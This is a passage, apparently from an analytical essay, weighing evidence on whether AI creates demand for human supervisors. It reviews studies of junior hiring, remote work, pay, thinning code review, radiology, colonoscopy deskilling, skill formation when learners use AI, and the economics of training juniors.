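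Even the gap for young workers is less certain than the headline figure implies. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the fifths most and least exposed to AI shrinks from about 18 points to 9. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the difference was about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

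The wider market for graduates is not collapsing either. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5 per cent. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. It also reports that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

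### Companies that adopted AI

The payroll data show which occupations are exposed to AI but not which companies use it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) identifies adopters by searching almost 200 million job advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to introduce generative AI into a firm's work or to operate it there. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for at least one. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 US firms had done so. These adopters are under 4 per cent of the firms but account for 16 per cent of the jobs in the data.

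Hosseini and Lichtinger use the online CVs of about 65 million workers to count junior and senior positions at each firm. Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to other firms, again mainly because adopters hired fewer people.

The senior figures are more relevant to supervision. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, and this trend continued unchanged after 2022. If adopters had suddenly needed senior people to supervise AI, that growth should have sped up. But the data end in early 2025, when few firms can have had many agents to supervise, so the need may have come later.

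The decline in junior employment began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly early for a new technology to replace workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms overestimated AI, some of the jobs could return.

A study by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs appears to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger. According to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the study covered more than 21,000 US firms and found that at those that spent most on AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it. Both results could be right, because a firm can take on more juniors and still shift its hiring towards seniors. Fast-growing firms may have more money to spend on AI and also hire more people of every kind, whereas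 Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm.

### The case for blaming remote work

Companies may also be hiring fewer juniors for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline to remote work. It examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points from its 2019 level in all four countries.

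The effects of AI and remote work on employment are hard to separate because they affect largely the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. When each is considered separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to a size that chance could explain. Firms that offered remote jobs in 2021–22 also later shifted towards senior hires.

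They explain this by the time senior colleagues spend on a beginner. Suppose a junior employee's work is worth $90,000 a year, she is paid $60,000, and she takes up 10 per cent of the time of a colleague whose time is worth $200,000 a year. The company gains $10,000 a year, plus whatever she will be worth once she has learned the job. If remote work makes her harder to supervise and she needs 15 per cent of her colleague's time, the immediate gain disappears, and the later gain shrinks too if she learns more slowly at home.

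According to the remote-work explanation, companies prefer experienced people because they need less supervision, not because they can supervise AI systems. Lambert and Schindler report that hires into senior positions ran 5 to 21 per cent above their pre-pandemic average, depending on the country. Without the remote-work explanation, this increase would look like good evidence that companies want people to supervise AI.

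The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds that junior and senior job advertisements began to diverge in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, with no break in the trend at its release. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of US firms reported using AI as late as September 2023.

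Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this. When they adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the difference for young workers fell only from 18 points to 15. When they copied the rival method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires in the payroll data. So the dispute seems to come from the use of different data, payroll records versus CVs and job advertisements. Payroll records show more directly who has a job, but ADP's clients aren't typical of the whole economy.

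Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison inside firms doesn't settle the matter either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so some of the adopters may be firms where juniors had already become harder to train. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the two causes worked together, because remote work had turned routine junior tasks into packages that a machine could read.

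### Pay

A shortage of supervisors should raise their pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. A shortage would probably show first in starting pay, because employers have to compete for new hires. Starting pay for older recruits did rise modestly faster in exposed jobs, but pay for people who stayed with the same employer grew slightly more slowly in those jobs. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so companies could be rewarding their best reviewers in ways these figures don't capture.

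Other studies of pay conflict with one another. Lambert and Schindler cite work by Azar and colleagues, which found that wages fell by an average of 4.5 per cent at exposed firms, and by about 6 per cent for people starting in junior and mid-level positions. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent effect of AI. None of these results suggests that people earn more for supervising AI.

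### More code and thinner review

The best direct evidence on supervision comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests.

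| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues estimate that the tools alone raised it to about 1.5 times, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests didn't come just from splitting work into smaller pieces.

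Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only 50%. If output per developer doubled while total output tripled, the number of people writing code must also have grown by about 50%, so the company doesn't seem to have moved people from writing code to reviewing it.

He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from their first human review to a merge, but a pull request can spend most of that time waiting. They didn't measure hours of review, though their counts allow a rough estimate. For every 100 pull requests before the target, people commented on 39 and approved 50 without comment. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and people commented on about 65 of them and approved about 155 without comment. If a review with comments takes half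 an hour and an approval without comment takes two minutes, total review time rose from 21 hours to 38, while the time per pull request fell from 13 minutes to 7.

Based on those assumed times, the company needed nearly 80 per cent more human review than before, which supports Panickssery's forecast. But people spent only about half as long on each change, and because there were 50 per cent more reviewers, each reviewer's hours rose by only about a fifth. An AI system now reviewed most changes, and in many cases a person only clicked to approve them.

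The company could see little reason to return to fuller review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss security flaws and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. But managers rely mostly on measures like these when deciding how many reviewers to hire, and by these measures, lighter review appears to save money without making the code worse.

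Noah Smith expected engineers to become more like bosses. At this company, managers also became more like engineers. Those who adopted AI increased their output by about 86 per cent, compared with 27 to 42 per cent for engineers, depending on rank. He et al. think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. Since AI was writing most of the code, the managers may have been supervising an agent much as they would a colleague, but they spent their time producing changes for other people to review.

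This was one company with generous budgets and an explicit target, so other firms may have changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller change in a wider sample of 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

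Some of the remaining review work is supervising AI reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89 per cent of developers checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they were reviewing were valid, and 79 per cent used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 13 and 23 per cent let AI generate review comments by itself. Interviews for the study suggest that developers turned to AI reviewers because they had too much to review. The survey is direct evidence that skilled people now spend working time checking AI, but not that this work has created new jobs, because the people doing it were already employed as developers.

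More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software either. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Much of the code may have gone unreleased because there were too few reviewers, in which case hiring more would be worthwhile. But the extra code may also have been of little use to anyone, and the download figures are some evidence of that. If customers don't want much more software, faster review won't raise demand enough to maintain supervisors' hours.

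### What advertisements ask for

Most studies of job advertisements don't measure demand for people to supervise AI systems, though advertisements should be the easiest place to find it. Temple University cites ZipRecruiter figures showing that entry-level jobs fell from 43.4 per cent of the site's advertisements in March 2023 to 38.6 per cent in March 2026. Lambert and Schindler found a similar shift towards jobs that require more than three years' experience. But an employer who asks for five years' experience may want somebody who can judge an AI agent's code, or just somebody who needs no training.

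Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model match the tasks in a sample of the advertisements to O\*NET, a standard US list of what each occupation does. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior advertisements but not in their senior ones. Tasks typical of senior jobs did not measurably move into junior advertisements. If juniors were becoming supervisors of AI, one might have expected their advertisements to ask for more judgement and review, so these results don't support this version of the forecast. However, O\*NET may have no entry for checking an agent's work, in which case the method would miss it.

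Advertisements for GenAI integrators are a more direct sign of demand, since over 10,000 firms sought people to introduce or run AI systems. Running an AI system usually involves some supervision, but an integrator might spend the whole week connecting software. A firm also counts as an adopter after placing just one advertisement, so the number of firms is a poor guide to the number of jobs. Advertisements for AI trainers remain the clearest requests for people to judge AI output, and that work is mostly short-term.

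Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, and AI has made them less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that employers who use AI to write advertisements post more of them with less intention of hiring anyone. A rise in advertisements for "AI oversight" would therefore need to be checked against payroll records, which list job titles but not the tasks people do.

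### Radiologists and customer-service staff

Radiology has been the standard test of predictions about AI and jobs for a decade. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for *Works in Progress* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that hospitals had more trouble than ever filling vacancies. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

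Mousa gave several reasons. AI systems that did well in tests often did worse in hospitals, where scanners and patients vary more. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to accept scans read without a doctor. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. And doctors tend to order more scans when scans become faster to read.

The radiology case is strong evidence that a good AI system doesn't quickly eliminate a profession, but weaker evidence that supervising AI creates work. Hospitals were short of radiologists mainly because they had so many scans, and in most cases the radiologists still read those scans themselves. In the Swedish mammography trial, which is closer to a test of supervision, the number of human readings fell by 44 per cent. If radiologists elsewhere worked that way, the number of scans would have to rise by nearly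 80 per cent to keep the total number of human readings the same.

Among customer-service representatives, by contrast, young people's employment fell after ChatGPT's release, while older workers' employment stayed fairly stable or grew. *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), shows this using the ADP data. The older workers may be handling the complaints that a chatbot can't resolve, which would make them the experts in a knowledge hierarchy. They may also just have kept their jobs while their employers stopped recruiting.

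Customer service and radiology differ in ways that affect how much supervision employers will pay for. A chatbot's wrong answer about a delivery date is easy to correct, and no law requires a qualified person to approve it first, whereas a hospital needs a licensed doctor to take responsibility for each scan reading. The occupations most like radiology are therefore the most likely to keep people in supervisory work, though not necessarily as many as now.

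## How will future supervisors learn their skills?

A hospital that keeps radiologists to take responsibility for its scans will have to replace them when they retire. Their successors will need to judge an AI system's work, and some economists doubt that enough people will have the skill. They argue that checking expert work takes expertise, which people have mostly gained by doing junior work. AI systems now do much of that junior work, so fewer people will learn to check what AI produces.

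Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise grows through study and practice and fades without them:

growth in expertise = *δ* × study^*γ* × (work practice + *σ* × simulated practice)^(1 − *γ*) − *d* × expertise

Here *δ* is the speed of learning, *d* is the share of expertise that fades each year, and *γ* is the relative importance of study. *σ* is the quality of simulated practice, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). Because the formula multiplies study by practice, someone with no practice gains no expertise, however long she studies.

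If *γ* is 0.3 and AI takes over 80 per cent of the work on which juniors used to practise, expertise falls in the long run to about 32 per cent of its old level. If juniors spend the freed time on simulated practice half as good as real work, it falls only to 70 per cent. These values are invented, and the paper has no new data on how people learn.

Some evidence supports parts of the argument. In the experiment with hidden faults in AI-written code, advanced programmers resolved far more faults than beginners. Companies have also hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, though remote work may explain much of that. It is less clear whether people still learn when they work with AI, and whether future supervisors will need the expertise that junior work used to provide.

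A shortage would also be slow to appear. Suppose an expert takes ten years to train and then works for 30. If a profession halves its intake today, its number of experts will stay the same for ten years, then fall each year by about 1.7 per cent of the original total. If the profession raises its intake only then, it will wait another ten years for the additional experts.

### Do experienced people lose their skills?

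AI might also weaken the skills of people who are already trained, a risk Bainbridge warned about in 1983 with automatic equipment. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from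 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas they would have found before in about one patient in 17.

This observational study compared two periods, so the patient groups may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall in detection rates remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which chance alone would tend to produce.

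In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. He suggests they may have been busier or changed their habits in a way that hurt their work when the AI was off.

Another figure in the study also suggests a wider cause than reliance on AI. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before they had it. If reliance were the only problem, one would expect them to do better than before whenever the AI was helping. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that reliance lowered the unaided rate, and that randomised trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI may therefore have exaggerated its benefit.

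A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
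|---|---|---|---|
| Seven doctors with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six doctors with over 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly after the researchers adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

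The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A temporary loss could still matter in an emergency, because a supervisor whose AI system suddenly fails will have been relying on it until then, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

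Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors is therefore weak.

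### Do beginners learn while AI does the work?

A beginner who uses AI may never learn the skill herself. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had at least a year of Python experience but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. All the participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, were told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

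The people who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 100. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, though everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

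The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them.

How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
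|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

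The 12 people who used AI to understand the work averaged about 69 per cent on the quiz, slightly better than the group without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged 33 per cent. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn or better at it. The groups were also small, and the quiz came straight after the coding tasks, so it can't show what people would know after six months on the job.

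Other trials that later tested people without AI also found little sign that AI help alone produces lasting learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems but, once they lost the tutor, scored below classmates who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues also tried a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, which largely avoided this harm. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the less experienced Norwegian doctors to keep the improvement they made with AI, but found no clear evidence that they did.

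*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested whether making help more costly protects learning. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could ask an AI for help at a high or low cost. Their scores rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with high-cost help and 1.32 with low-cost help. This order is consistent with easy help hindering learning, but the difference between no AI and low-cost AI was only weakly significant.

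### Do supervisors need the old training?

Junior work was never designed as training, and much of it is repetitive. Catalini and colleagues themselves think AI-generated simulations could teach people faster than ordinary jobs do. At the online shop, a bank may send a particular late reply once a year, so a junior engineer might see it twice in two years. A simulator could give her 50 versions in an afternoon, including some in which the obvious fix charges the customer again.

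This is a good reason to expect simulated practice to prepare people better than junior work does for rare faults that somebody already understands. It is less convincing for faults that nobody has thought to simulate, which are where the shop most needs a person. Catalini and colleagues also cite no trial comparing people trained in simulation with people who learned on the job.

Supervisors may also need different skills from the people who used to do the work. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They expect reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts to remain important for supervision. A training course could spend more time on these skills and less on writing code. Their results are a warning, though, because the people with AI did worse on these skills.

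Working competence may be enough for much of this work. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users. In colonoscopy, too, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps at least as often as their seniors, though they saw different patients and may have overestimated the polyps' size. Pedersen and colleagues also cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies.

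If supervision mostly means directing an agent and recognising familiar faults, companies can train people for it fairly quickly. Learning to resolve hidden faults may take longer, since the few advanced programmers in the Python experiment resolved more of them than the intermediate programmers did.

### Who pays for the beginners?

Even if juniors can learn to supervise AI, an employer may not want to pay for them to learn. Suppose a junior at the shop does work worth $90,000 a year and costs $80,000 ($60,000 in pay and $20,000 of her colleagues' time), so the shop gains $10,000 a year. If an AI agent can do the same work for $15,000, her work is worth only $15,000 to the shop, which then loses $65,000 a year by employing her.

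After two years the shop has spent $130,000 on her training. It could recover this by paying her $26,000 a year less than she is worth for five years, but then a rival that has trained nobody can offer her more. If the shop matches the offer, it never gets its money back. Every company in the industry would benefit from more trained engineers, but each does better if another company trains them.

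The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1962 that in a competitive market, workers pay for training in general skills themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. The shop's junior now brings in $5,000 a year less than her colleagues' time costs the shop, so she would have to work for nothing and also pay the shop $5,000 a year. Few people could afford that without a loan or a public grant. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar change, from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice" in simulators.

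Employers sometimes pay for general training. Singh and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Pischke showing that this can happen when pay rises more slowly than skill, since the employer keeps part of the value a trained worker adds. They also offer a newer reason. If salary bands stop companies from competing on pay, they may compete by offering jobs in which people learn. In their model, a company decides how much work to give a person when AI would do it better. If workers care enough about learning, those who can move to a rival may get more of this work than those who can't.

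But in that model, competition for staff might help a mid-career engineer while leaving the next generation untrained. When workers can't leave, the company involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and it may need them if the AI fails. When workers can leave, the company can shift its effort to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth more to them and involving them reduces output less. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether companies behave this way.

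### Which remedies have been tried?

The World Economic Forum's essay on the oversight paradox recommends regular practice without AI and compares it to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. It offers no trial of the idea in office work, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. Once they had AI, the doctors did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than most companies would allow, but their unaided detection still fell. If reliance on AI caused the fall, frequent practice didn't prevent it. Doctors may also need to find out what they missed, which they don't learn from an ordinary colonoscopy.

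Unaided practice is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Unaided practice can also mean worse care for patients, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than without it. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded cases with known answers, which would also let it measure each doctor's unaided skill.

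Protected training posts address the cost of training. A government or professional body could pay part of a junior's wages, or charge every company in an industry a levy and return it to those that train people. The post could require a minimum number of cases, which research can help set. Pedersen and colleagues cite one estimate that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. But a funded post doesn't guarantee learning, because a junior who hands all her work to an AI agent may finish the post knowing little more than when she started.

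Some employers therefore control when juniors can use AI. Singh and colleagues report that institutions have required people to handle a minimum number of cases before getting access, or to commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they turn to AI. These rules fit what Shen and Tamkin found about people who kept thinking for themselves, but Singh and colleagues give no results from the rules.

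In an apprenticeship built around review, a junior would check AI work beside an experienced colleague who explains what she missed. The closest evidence is the Python experiment, in which feedback seemed to help people find hidden faults but experience with AI agents did not. A junior who reviews work also loses the chance to make her own errors, and Shen and Tamkin's unaided group seems to have learned from making theirs.

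The most promising arrangement probably combines working without AI with reviewing its output. At the shop, a junior could spend a morning writing her own code for failed payments, then look for a planted fault in the agent's version and go through both with the engineer. A large company could test this cheaply by randomly assigning half of its recruits to work this way for six months, then counting how many planted faults each group finds without AI.
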